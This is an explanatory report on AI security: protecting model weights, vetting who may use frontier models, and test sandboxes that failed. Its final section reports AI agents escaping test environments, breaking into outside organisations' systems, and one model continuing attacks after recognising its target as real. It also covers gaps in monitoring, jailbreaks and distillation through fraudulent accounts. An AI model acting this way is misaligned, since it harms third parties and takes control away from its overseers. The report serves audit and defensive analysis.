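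The size of model weights makes them easier to protect. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think tank report that draws on input from 21 security experts, notes that the weights of a frontier model can fill terabytes. Nobody can memorize them or pass them on in conversation, and they are hard to send out of the data center unnoticed.

A zone designed to protect weights protects know-how less well. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), the techniques behind a model are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and some can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A rival might learn to train a similar model even if the weights never left the data center.

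### Five levels of attacker

A 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defines five security levels by the type of attacker a system should be able to withstand.

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | Those states' top-priority operations |

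Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarizes a report co-written by the security firm's chief executive. According to the summary, the report identifies 38 distinct ways to steal weights, estimates how feasible each would be for different attackers, and recommends preliminary benchmarks for each security level.

An auditor can check whether a company has implemented a list of measures, but the claim that its defenses "would withstand a cybercrime syndicate" is a prediction, which can become false even if the defenses don't change. Nevo warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly help attackers with fewer resources, so measures that were enough for SL3 in 2024 may no longer be.

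### A draft standard for Level 5

The most detailed work on the top level, SL5, comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project founded in March 2025 whose participants include security staff from AI companies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), which the task force published as a first draft in March 2026, describes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts who spend years on one operation, with a budget of up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. The draft is meant to enable AI companies to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to, so it concentrates on what takes longest to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. It supplements NIST SP 800-53, the catalog of controls that FedRAMP also uses.

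The design has two layers. The outer layer is an air-gapped network, which has no connection to any outside network but can link several secured sites. The inner layer consists of *Weight Enclaves*, the only places where machines handle the most sensitive weights directly, for example to train or run a model. Only tested and signed software may run in an enclave, so researchers who want to write code and try it immediately have to do so elsewhere in the air-gapped network.

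Each enclave must fit in one facility, and enclaves at different sites must not connect directly. Any transfer too large for an enclave's egress limit must travel on encrypted drives. These rules conflict with the industry's move toward linked data centers. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, and they list this as an open question.

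Government work is at an earlier stage. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft released in July, analyzes threats and security gaps and makes basic recommendations, but it doesn't set a level that an auditor could certify a data center against. The law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) describes the NIST draft as a response to the Trump administration's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centers. The agenda for NIST's July workshop (NIST, 2026) included the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3, and a framework from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

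### Which companies meet which level

In the May 2025 talk *Security*, a leader of the SL5 Task Force said that the AI companies' security levels were not publicly stated anywhere and gave a personal estimate of them. No independent assessor appears to have published a level for a leading company since then.

In May 2025, Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model under a standard called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes the standard as suitable against sophisticated non-state attackers. SL3, which belongs to a different scale, is similar but covers insiders, whereas Anthropic revised its policy in the same month to exclude sophisticated insiders from ASL-3.

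Some outsiders doubt that Anthropic met even this standard. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a LessWrong post, notes that the standard covered corporate espionage teams. The dispute is partly about how to treat employees of the cloud companies that host Anthropic's models, who may have physical access to the machines. An audit that covered only Anthropic's own staff and offices would miss these employees.

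Anthropic does not claim to meet SL4. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, mentions SL4 only in recommendations for the whole industry. For example, security "roughly in line with" SL4 would probably be necessary once AI could fully automate the work of large research teams. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

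### Fewer copies and fewer people

The simplest defense is to keep few copies of the weights, since each one must be guarded. According to the May 2025 talk, researchers sometimes still had weights on their own machines, including laptops, though the speaker expected this to become less common. Anthropic (2026) lists plans from October 2024 for research tools that would let staff work without direct access to the weights.

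The same plans require people who do need access to get approval from more than one person. An engineer gives a reason, confirms the request with a hardware device and waits for a colleague to approve it. The access is temporary and covers only what the task needs. Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing such a rule with cryptography, for instance by dividing a secret key between two people. Even if an administrator could switch off an approval setting, they couldn't unlock the weights with only half of the key.

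Two-person approval fails if both people are dishonest, or if one approves everything without looking. Vetting staff reduces the chance of collusion. The SL5 draft has five tiers of vetting, from baseline checks to verified interviews with the employee and their references, and monitoring increases with each tier. Only people in the top tier may enter the secure area unescorted, and always in pairs. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet people well enough to stop a determined state, and think governments may have to help.

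The draft also counts AI models as possible insiders, because a misaligned model might sabotage research or try to copy itself out. For now, the draft relies on the general defenses and has no measures specifically for this threat.

### Encrypted weights and attestation

Companies can encrypt weights on disks and cables, but a chip has to decrypt them to do calculations. *Confidential computing* uses hardware to keep the readable weights away from the rest of the server, including its administrators. It typically relies on attestation, and the process might work like this:

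1. When the AI chip starts, it computes a digital fingerprint of its internal software and settings.
2. It signs the fingerprint with a key that the server can't read.
3. A separate machine checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with an approved version.
4. If they match, the machine sends the chip the key to the weights over an encrypted connection.
5. The chip blocks the server from its memory, decrypts the weights internally, and encrypts whatever it later sends out.

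An intruder who controlled the server would then see only encrypted data. But Thiergart and colleagues find that current commercial chips fall short of SL5. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory protection and code checking depend partly on the server's main processor. Makers of commercial systems also don't promise that their products will withstand physical attacks, and researchers have reported flaws in such hardware protections. Better designs will take years, so the SL5 draft tells AI companies to involve chipmakers early.

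Attestation is better evidence than the operator's own statement because the operator can't easily forge the signature. However, the auditor has to trust the chip's maker. A matching fingerprint shows only that the chip runs the approved software, which may have bugs. Attestation also can't detect a copy of the weights on a machine outside the scheme.

### How much time an egress limit buys

An egress limit caps how fast data can leave the zone. The minimum time for the weights to leave is:

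*time = size of the weights ÷ maximum rate*

Sending one terabyte (8 trillion bits) at 100 megabits per second takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. The table also shows the estimated number of users the same connection could serve at once if each received 50 tokens per second at four bytes per token.

| Maximum rate | Time for 1 terabyte to leave | Users served at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 625,000 |
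| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 62,500 |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 6,250 |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 625 |
| 10 kilobits per second | 25 years | 6 |

At most of these rates, the limit only gives the defender time to notice a leak. At 1 megabit per second, a one-terabyte model takes 93 days to copy, but the whole model can still be stolen if nobody is watching. If a security team is confident of finding a leak within a week, it can allow at most 13 megabits per second for a model of that size. At 10 kilobits per second, detection matters much less because the model would probably be obsolete before the transfer finished. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that it holds even if other defenses fail.

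Limiting the rate of outbound data protects small models less than large ones. At 1 megabit per second, an attacker could copy out a 20-gigabyte model in 44 hours. The SL5 draft therefore assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary, and calls for other controls if they aren't. The permitted rates also add up across sites. If five data centers hold the same 1-terabyte model and each may send out 1 megabit per second, the minimum time to copy it out falls from 93 days to about 19.

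Limiting the total amount of data that leaves a data center gives a simpler guarantee. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. This is 1% of a one-terabyte model. But the guarantee holds only if the limit covers every way data can leave, so guards would have to stop people from carrying drives out.

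A leak that stays below the limit on traffic volume may not look unusual, so monitoring volume isn't enough. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking whether the model would have produced the outgoing answers. It also recommends requiring every message that leaves the server to match an incoming request, and running know-your-customer checks on the people who send requests.

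### Anthropic's egress limits

Anthropic introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" with ASL-3 in May 2025, as one of more than 100 security controls. The bandwidth controls limit the rate of outgoing traffic from the environments that hold the weights, though Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the rate. Security systems can also block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. Anthropic expected to eventually set the limits low enough to make stealing the weights undetected very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise seriously compromised its systems. Anthropic found that adding the controls also forced it to learn how data was leaving its internal systems.

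Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026, and has no explicit rule on egress. Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections, including "a number of noteworthy security controls", and links to the 2025 announcement. But it adds that "specifics may change", so it could replace the egress limit with another control it considered equally robust.

The policy does require some disclosure. If Anthropic describes a protection in one of its regular Risk Reports, it must either keep the protection as described or track and report noteworthy changes. Such changes do occur. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a review on a security blog, finds that concern about AI-assisted hacking led to changes throughout Anthropic's report, including in its appendix on weight security.

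Anthropic says it has stopped listing required controls for future AI capabilities because it found such lists too rigid, and that it prefers to specify what a developer should be able to argue about its risks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, concludes that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

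Allowing "equally robust" alternatives to an egress limit makes sense for engineers, who may find something better. It also makes an auditor's work harder, because an auditor can measure an egress limit in megabits per second but has no unit for robustness. Anthropic could let an auditor measure the limit and publish only whether copying the weights out would take longer than, say, 30 days, which would reveal little.

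The policy's own audit would not fill this gap. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to review whether it followed its main procedures, and the review explicitly does not focus on "substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published its Risk Reports on time and never test a security control. The policy requires broader outside review of a Risk Report only in certain cases, such as when the report covers highly capable models and has significant redactions.

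### What an auditor can test

An auditor with access to the data center could collect several kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it can show | What the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Configurations | The egress limit, approval rules and permitted software on the day of the visit | That the network plan includes every connection, and that the settings stay the same |
| Logs | Who used the weights and how much data left over a period | That nobody altered the logs or worked on an unlogged machine |
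| Exercises | Whether the controls stop a test team, and how quickly staff respond | That a stronger attacker would also fail |
| Attestation reports | Which chips run approved software | The chipmaker's design and keys, and the list of chips |

An exercise can test both the egress limit and the staff who monitor it. With the company's agreement, a tester tries to send a harmless file the size of the model out of the zone. Suppose the rate never exceeds 10 megabits per second and staff stop the transfer after 36 hours. Up to 162 gigabytes could have left, or 16% of a one-terabyte model. This figure is more informative than a check of the settings, because a low limit with slow staff can let out more data than a higher limit with alert staff. SP 800-53 includes a control for regular exfiltration tests but leaves the interval to each organization, as does the SL5 draft.

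No auditor can reproduce the SL5 attacker, which could have 1,000 experts working for several years. If ten testers fail to extract the weights in a month, that is little evidence that such an attacker would fail too. The test is still useful if they succeed, because a company whose weights a small team can extract is clearly below the top security levels.

The hardest thing to verify is that no other copy of the weights exists. An auditor can compare the company's list of copies with its storage records and backups, but these can't rule out a copy made before logging began. Anthropic's 2024 plans include decoys, such as fake weights that nobody has a legitimate reason to open. An alert from a decoy is strong evidence of an intruder, but a lack of alerts may only mean that an intruder didn't open the decoys.

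### Serving millions of users

The main objection to strict isolation is that AI companies make money by connecting their models to the public. If a million people each receive 50 tokens per second, the service sends out 1.6 gigabits per second. At that rate, a terabyte could leave in 83 minutes, so any limit on outgoing data loose enough for such a service gives defenders very little time to respond.

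Thiergart and colleagues reply that SL5 is primarily for a company close to automating its own AI research. At that point, they expect more of a model's value to come from internal research than from serving customers. The isolated network would then have far fewer users, and processing results inside the enclave and sending out only what is needed could cut traffic further. This argument is persuasive for a model the company keeps to itself, but the problem returns when the company sells access.

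RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes an SL5 design for data centers that run trained models. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and uses data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. A diode on the incoming line can let users' questions in and nothing out. The answers must still leave the data center, so the outgoing line would need its own controls.

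Compression could reduce the outgoing traffic. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* notes that text is extremely compressible, while weights are generally harder to compress, so compression helps the defender more than the thief. But even if the text were compressed tenfold, the bandwidth needed to serve a million users would still be enough to send out a terabyte of weights in about 14 hours.

The same paper suggests a more radical arrangement, in which the strongest model never writes to users directly. A weaker "gateway" model writes the replies and asks the stronger one a limited number of questions. Ten yes-or-no answers take ten bits, while an uncompressed reply of 500 tokens takes 16,000 bits. If a million users each needed ten such answers per minute, the strong model would send out about 170 kilobits per second, and at that rate sending a terabyte would take a year and a half. However,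 ten bits can correct or guide the weaker model but can't carry a long computer program that only the stronger model can write.

Anthropic has become more optimistic about isolation. In May 2026, it wrote in its safety roadmap that it was skeptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years (Anthropic, 2026). By October 19, it had built prototype environments to test how much isolation would slow its work and planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future", but it had not concentrated on the accompanying physical security (Anthropic, *Previous goals*, 2026). *Previous goals* gives no figure for the loss of productivity and doesn't specify whether the isolated systems will serve the public or only Anthropic's staff.

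## Restricting who may use a model

A developer can keep its weights locked inside a data center and still serve someone it meant to exclude, because a user needs only an account. So AI companies also control who may open an account and what each account can do. This kind of zone consists of people and firms, and its limits depend on how well the company knows them.

### From countries to owners

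The simplest limit is a list of countries where a company offers its service. By 2025, Anthropic refused commercial service to companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, among other countries, and OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025).

A provider can apply such a list by checking the country of the customer's payment card and the network address the customer connects from. Both checks cost little and run automatically, so they suit a service with millions of users. But a card only shows who pays, and a network address may belong to an intermediary. Even accurate checks miss a restricted company's foreign subsidiaries. BIS added its headquarters test for chips to close the same loophole.

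Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025) bars organizations from using the company's services if their ownership puts them under control from an unsupported region, wherever they operate. This includes any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those regions. Anthropic argues that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or work with intelligence services, and that a foreign subsidiary can't easily resist. It also fears that such companies would use its models to improve their own.

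Ownership can be hard to judge. Suppose a company in Shanghai owns 70% of a holding company in the Cayman Islands, which owns 60% of a software firm in Singapore. Multiplying the stakes gives the Shanghai company 42% of the software firm, which is below the limit. But the Shanghai company controls the holding company, which controls the software firm. Anthropic's wording about control seems to exclude the firm, though the announcement gives no method for calculating ownership. An auditor checking this one customer would need ownership records from Singapore and the Cayman Islands, and would need to know which method Anthropic's staff use.

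### Why companies began to vet users

Country and ownership rules don't help with an eligible customer whose request could be useful or harmful. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes two cases in which researchers used Claude models to study or redesign toxins. The work could have led to medicines or poisons. Anthropic's automatic filter is meant to keep novices from making known biological weapons, so it let most of the work through, as intended. Anthropic concludes that a filter can't reliably judge intent in such technical work, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programs for trusted users.

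Cybersecurity has the same problem. A defender can use an *exploit*, a program that takes advantage of a security flaw, to learn what to fix, but an attacker can use it to break in. In February 2026, OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which used automated identity checks to give defenders more freedom. The program is now called Daybreak.

Daybreak became more important in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that Astra will review and patch code for the public but refuses more advanced requests, such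 as writing a proof-of-concept exploit. The table is based on the rules OpenAI had published by late November 2026.

| Access | Who can get it | What Astra does | Specialized cyber models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Customers whose plan includes Astra | Applies the standard safeguards | None |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organizations | Applies the standard safeguards, though several other models refuse less | None |
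| Daybreak Red | Approved businesses and other organizations, with rare exceptions for individuals | Refuses less | GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with a further approval |

This zone sets different limits for different users of the same model. A student and a professional security tester can both use Astra, but the account settings determine what it will do for each of them. OpenAI also trained Astra so that it can refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk.

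Such a model is open to *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. A member of the public who found a good enough jailbreak could get Red-level help without joining Daybreak. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted jailbreaks much better than its predecessor in internal and external testing. A jailbreak is useless to someone who has no access to the model. GPT-6 Cyber has this protection, as do Anthropic's Mythos models, which are not open to the general public. Anthropic offered the first, Mythos Preview, to selected organizations through a security initiative called Project Glasswing, and later announced it was adding about 150 more organizations in over fifteen countries.

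For the most dangerous requests, Red approval matters far more than Blue. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of how often models comply with advanced hacking requests, such as requests for ways to bypass a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier general model, completed 1.5% of them with standard access and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red, completed 95.0%. The test does not measure skill, and it leaves out the routine defensive work for which Blue exists.

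### Getting in and staying in

Individuals who apply for Blue must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan and verify their identity. They also need a physical security key, a small device used for signing in, so that a stolen password is not enough to take over the account. Organizations may have to describe their security expertise, the defensive work they plan and the accounts they would use. OpenAI weighs the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen cyber defense more broadly. Buying a subscription or signing a contract does not guarantee approval.

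After an organization is approved, an administrator must switch Daybreak on for particular users or projects before they can use it. Users may test only systems that they own or have permission to test, and they may not resell their access or build it into a product for customers. For GPT-6 Cyber, the organization must also list the network addresses from which it will connect.

This arrangement makes each organization responsible for part of the zone. OpenAI vets the firm, but the firm chooses which employees get access. If an administrator forgets to remove access for someone who has changed jobs, an audit of OpenAI alone could miss the mistake.

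OpenAI monitors use after approval and may temporarily revoke access to the models if suspicious cyber activity passes set thresholds. GPT-6 Cyber also checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behavior, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

### False accounts

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how such restrictions fail. They concern *distillation*, training one model on the outputs of another. Developers often distill their own models, but Anthropic's terms don't allow competitors to distill Claude. The limits on outgoing data that protect weights do little to prevent distillation, because competitors get the outputs through the ordinary service.

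Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Eastland's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model* reports that in June, Anthropic accused operators linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts. In September, Anthropic raised its estimate, attributing over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba.

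The June figures help explain why such campaigns are hard to spot. Kundu, in *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*, dates the campaign from April 22 to June 5, so each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day, which would be normal for a busy programmer. A limit on each account's use would have missed most of this traffic. Anthropic instead looks for many accounts that send similar requests or share payment methods.

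Closing accounts also failed to keep banned users out. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group. Anthropic also banned a reseller that served virologists in countries where Claude is unavailable, but the reseller regained access within days.

Some users may not know they are inside the zone. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as its own model's. A check on the account holder would not have identified those customers.

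These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and has urged the US government to act against them. Alibaba declined to comment on the June letter, and the three companies accused in February had not responded when TechInformed reported the allegations. But Just Security reports that OpenAI independently told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. The exact totals are uncertain, but there is good evidence that country and ownership rules did not keep determined companies out.

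Anthropic reports no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. This suggests a short list of vetted users is harder to get around than public sign-up, though Anthropic can only report the attempts it detects.

### Access through a supplier

Vetting customers doesn't stop people from gaining access in other ways. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small group had gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview, partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to Fortune (2026), which relayed the report, the group still had access and had used the model continuously since its release, though not for cyberattacks.

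Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through "one of our third-party vendor environments", but did not confirm that the access had occurred. If the report is accurate, the group still had access to one of the most restricted models in the industry after about two weeks. An audit of Anthropic's customer list would not have found the group, since its members did not need to be customers. The audit would also have to cover suppliers and their staff.

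### What an auditor could measure

Companies usually report how many accounts they have banned. That number can rise because detection has improved or because abuse has increased, so it is a poor measure of how well the zone works. Three other measures would be more useful.

| Measure | How to get it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| False admissions | Recheck a random sample of approved users; submit test applications with false details | The same false documents may fool the auditor |
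| Time to detect | Have testers imitate prohibited use, and time the first alert | Real intruders may be more careful than the testers |
| Time to revoke | Time the period from the alert until every related account is closed | The same people may return under other names |

Sampling works better for a vetted program than for a public service. Suppose an auditor rechecks 1,000 random accounts and finds no false ones. In a program with 5,000 members, the auditor can be 95% confident that at most 13 are false. In a public service with 10 million accounts, up to about 30,000 could be false at the same confidence level, more than Anthropic counted in the Alibaba campaign it reported in June.

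The two delays determine how much an intruder can get:

*exchanges obtained = exchanges per day × (days to detect + days to revoke)*

At its peak, the Alibaba campaign reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day. If a company took seven days to notice a campaign running at that rate and another day to close the accounts, the operator would have about 24 million exchanges, more than the total for the three companies in Anthropic's February report. For hacking, even a few hours may be too long, because a user who gets one working exploit can keep it after losing the account.

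Past cases alone would make a company look better at detecting prohibited use than it is, because they leave out the intruders it never found. Auditors therefore need tests in which they know when the prohibited use began. They should also record how long a banned operator stays out, because closing an account within an hour achieves little if the operator is back the next day.

Banned operators can also move to another provider. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now share information about distillation attempts, according to Eastland. This should make switching providers harder.

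### Privacy

Monitoring works best when a provider keeps a record of what customers ask. Some customers, such as hospitals and law firms, may be unable to allow this, so they can use *zero data retention*, under which the provider doesn't keep their requests. Anthropic found that the reseller serving virologists had used this to hide its traffic, and argues that safe access to advanced biological capabilities requires some data retention.

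OpenAI offers a compromise called Private Safety Processing. Automated systems look for patterns across a customer's related requests, but OpenAI's staff can't read the content. According to CDO Magazine, staff don't hold the encryption keys, and they receive only a narrow signal about the type of activity when the system identifies a risk. If the system works as described, it answers much of the objection. But it also makes mistakes harder to correct, because neither OpenAI's staff nor an auditor could read the request behind a signal without the customer's help.

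### Who gets left out

Legitimate security researchers complain that the safeguards block their work. Leading models often refuse requests from many defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Some say the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA. Independent researchers can't apply for Red, however skilled they are.

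OpenAI is responding by admitting more people. It says that thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak, and it plans to extend Astra's reduced refusals to Blue. Vetting users is also less restrictive than refusing dangerous requests from everyone. But each new organization brings in employees and contractors whom OpenAI has not vetted itself.

Anthropic's ownership rule excludes more people, and depends less on what they do. When Anthropic reviewed a month of activity linked to "adversarial state institutions", it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic could reply that it can't tell in advance which projects will serve a military. That is a reasonable argument for restricting its most capable models, but a weaker one for restricting a chatbot that helps a Chinese-owned shop in Paris answer its mail.

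### Who decides

A private company makes these decisions, and it may have commercial reasons to favor large customers or exclude rivals. OpenAI publishes the factors it considers but not how it weighs them. On its troubleshooting page, OpenAI tells applicants whose verification it rejects to review the requirements and follow the instructions in the notice.

Companies can reply that they know their models best and can change a rule in days. Government rules can also be cruder. Kundu reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models because of concerns about China and other countries, and that Anthropic then disabled public access to both models worldwide while it waited for clarification.

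Discretion would be easier to accept with outside checks. An auditor who already samples approved applicants could also sample rejected ones and publish the share of rejections that were mistakes. Without that figure, a company could reduce its false admissions by turning away nearly everyone.

### When the weights are public

All of these controls work only if users must reach the model through the developer's service or through a cloud company that runs it for the developer. OpenAI plans to remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on February 1, 2027, and even approved customers will then be unable to use it there. If OpenAI had published the weights, people could keep running their own copies.

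Open release therefore ends this kind of zone. Nobody needs an account any more, so the developer has no applicants to vet, no requests to monitor and no access to revoke. A license can still prohibit some uses, but the developer may never learn that someone has broken it. Users can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. The developer has to decide before release whether the model is safe for everyone to use, including people who would have failed vetting.

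A restricted model's abilities can also become public without its developer's consent if a competitor distills the model and publishes the result. Anthropic says the capabilities then spread "beyond any single government's control". DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba have published the weights of some of their models. A distilled copy is usually less capable than the original, but Anthropic says the original's safeguards don't carry over. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* is pessimistic about stopping distillation.

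For many capabilities, restricting access may therefore only delay misuse. The delay can still be worthwhile in cybersecurity, where defenders can use the stronger model to find and patch flaws before attackers have a similar one. It is less helpful against biological weapons, because a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute than a software patch.

Some control remains after an open release, because the largest models need many expensive chips to run at scale. Data centers can refuse to rent chips to a customer, and export rules require some of them to check who their customers are. But these checks can't restrict who uses a small model that runs on a laptop.

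## Test environments that were not isolated

Vetting users doesn't help if the model itself crosses the boundary. AI companies train and test *agents*, which are models that take actions such as running code, in closed environments known as sandboxes. When a company tests an agent's hacking ability, it often turns off the safeguards that customers get, because it wants to measure what the model can do. The sandbox then has to keep the agent away from real systems. In 2026, several sandboxes failed to do so:

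- In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.
- On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organizations during cybersecurity tests.
- On September 20, an OpenAI agent in a training run contacted a chatbot outside the company.

Meta and Moonshot AI also reported similar incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

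### What the companies had declared

OpenAI set up its own test environment and meant it to have no internet access. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the sandboxes could use an internal service for installing software, and that this service had a limited internet connection. The zone therefore consisted of the sandboxes and everything they could reach.

For Anthropic's tests, the security firm Irregular provided the environment and Anthropic wrote the prompt. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about it until July.

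The prompt's false statement that Claude was offline also made the incidents worse, because it led Claude to treat real companies' systems as part of the exercise. The oldest of the three models kept attacking even after identifying its target as real, while the newest stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from these three cases, which were not a controlled comparison.

There is no standard definition of "sandboxed" that an auditor could have applied. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, recommends a draft scheme that divides a sandbox into seven layers, including its network boundary and its protection of passwords and keys. Each layer is scored for strength from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means nothing enforces the limit, 1 means the software inside can ignore it, and 2 means the software can't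 get around it but an operator can change it. A network boundary that exists only in the prompt would score 0.

### Tested or assumed

OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before July. The agents got out through flaws that were unknown at the time, so the test had shown only that the testers couldn't find a way out.

OpenAI had a second defense, chain-of-thought monitoring, but did not use it on these tests. The monitors check the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and they covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An auditor who looked only at the monitored activity would not have found that these tests were unmonitored.

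In Anthropic's case, the companies assumed that the test environments were isolated. Anthropic acknowledges that careful checks of every internet path before the tests could have revealed the problem. A basic check takes little work: before each test, a program on every machine tries to contact an outside server, and the test goes ahead only if every attempt fails. This would probably have caught the open connection in Anthropic's tests, but not the unknown flaws in OpenAI's.

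Sampling the records afterward is a poor substitute for a connection test, which can find an open path even if no agent has used it. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the three incidents in six of them. If an auditor had picked 1,000 runs at random, the chance of including at least one of the six would have been about 4%, rising to about 36% with 10,000 runs.

### From event to discovery

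The time between an event and its discovery shows how long a zone can be open without the people responsible for it knowing. The table also includes a case where an OpenAI agent opened files on an Australian Medicare portal. The delay in discovering this reflects badly on OpenAI's monitoring, whether or not the company meant the agent to be isolated.

| Case | Event | Discovery | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
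| OpenAI and Hugging Face | July 11 | July 19 (8 days) | Public on July 21 (10 days) |
| Anthropic, earliest incident | April | July 24 (85–114 days) | Organizations notified on July 27 (88–117 days); public on July 30 (91–120 days) |
| Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | August (44–74 days) | Government told on September 10 (84 days) |
| OpenAI training run | September 20 | Within 15 minutes | Public the following week |

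The figures for Hugging Face depend on the starting date. Agents first obtained secrets from its servers on July 11, but OpenAI's timeline shows an agent with unintended internet access on May 26, 56 days before public disclosure.

An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May. But the leaders who responded to a related security incident on July 5 didn't understand its significance, and the company restarted the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. An auditor should therefore measure both the delay until any employee notices a problem and the delay until someone with the authority to stop the work understands it, which was about seven weeks in this case.

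Hugging Face publicly reported the intrusion on July 16, three days before OpenAI's own alert. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so. Anthropic found its incidents through a review it began because of OpenAI's disclosure. The two organizations it had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed anything. Without the Hugging Face incident, the others might have stayed hidden much longer.

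Disclosure also depends on what a company counts as an incident. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring. OpenAI knew but did not disclose it, and later explained that it hadn't considered it a security incident. On September 16, OpenAI introduced a framework for reporting such behavior and released six reports. The earliest case dated from October 2025, about 11 months earlier.

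All of these dates come from companies describing their own failures. As with the misuse of accounts, known cases make detection look better than it is, so an auditor would also need to stage a harmless escape without warning and time the response.

### Fifteen minutes to notice, two hours to stop

OpenAI detected the September case much faster. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the monitoring system flagged the agent within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. But OpenAI stopped the run only after 2.5 hours.

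Under a rule OpenAI had introduced in August, staff were expected to pause any activity that triggered an alert in the most severe category unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Either they didn't put this alert in that category or they missed the deadline by a wide margin. OpenAI would have done very well in an audit that recorded only the time to detection.

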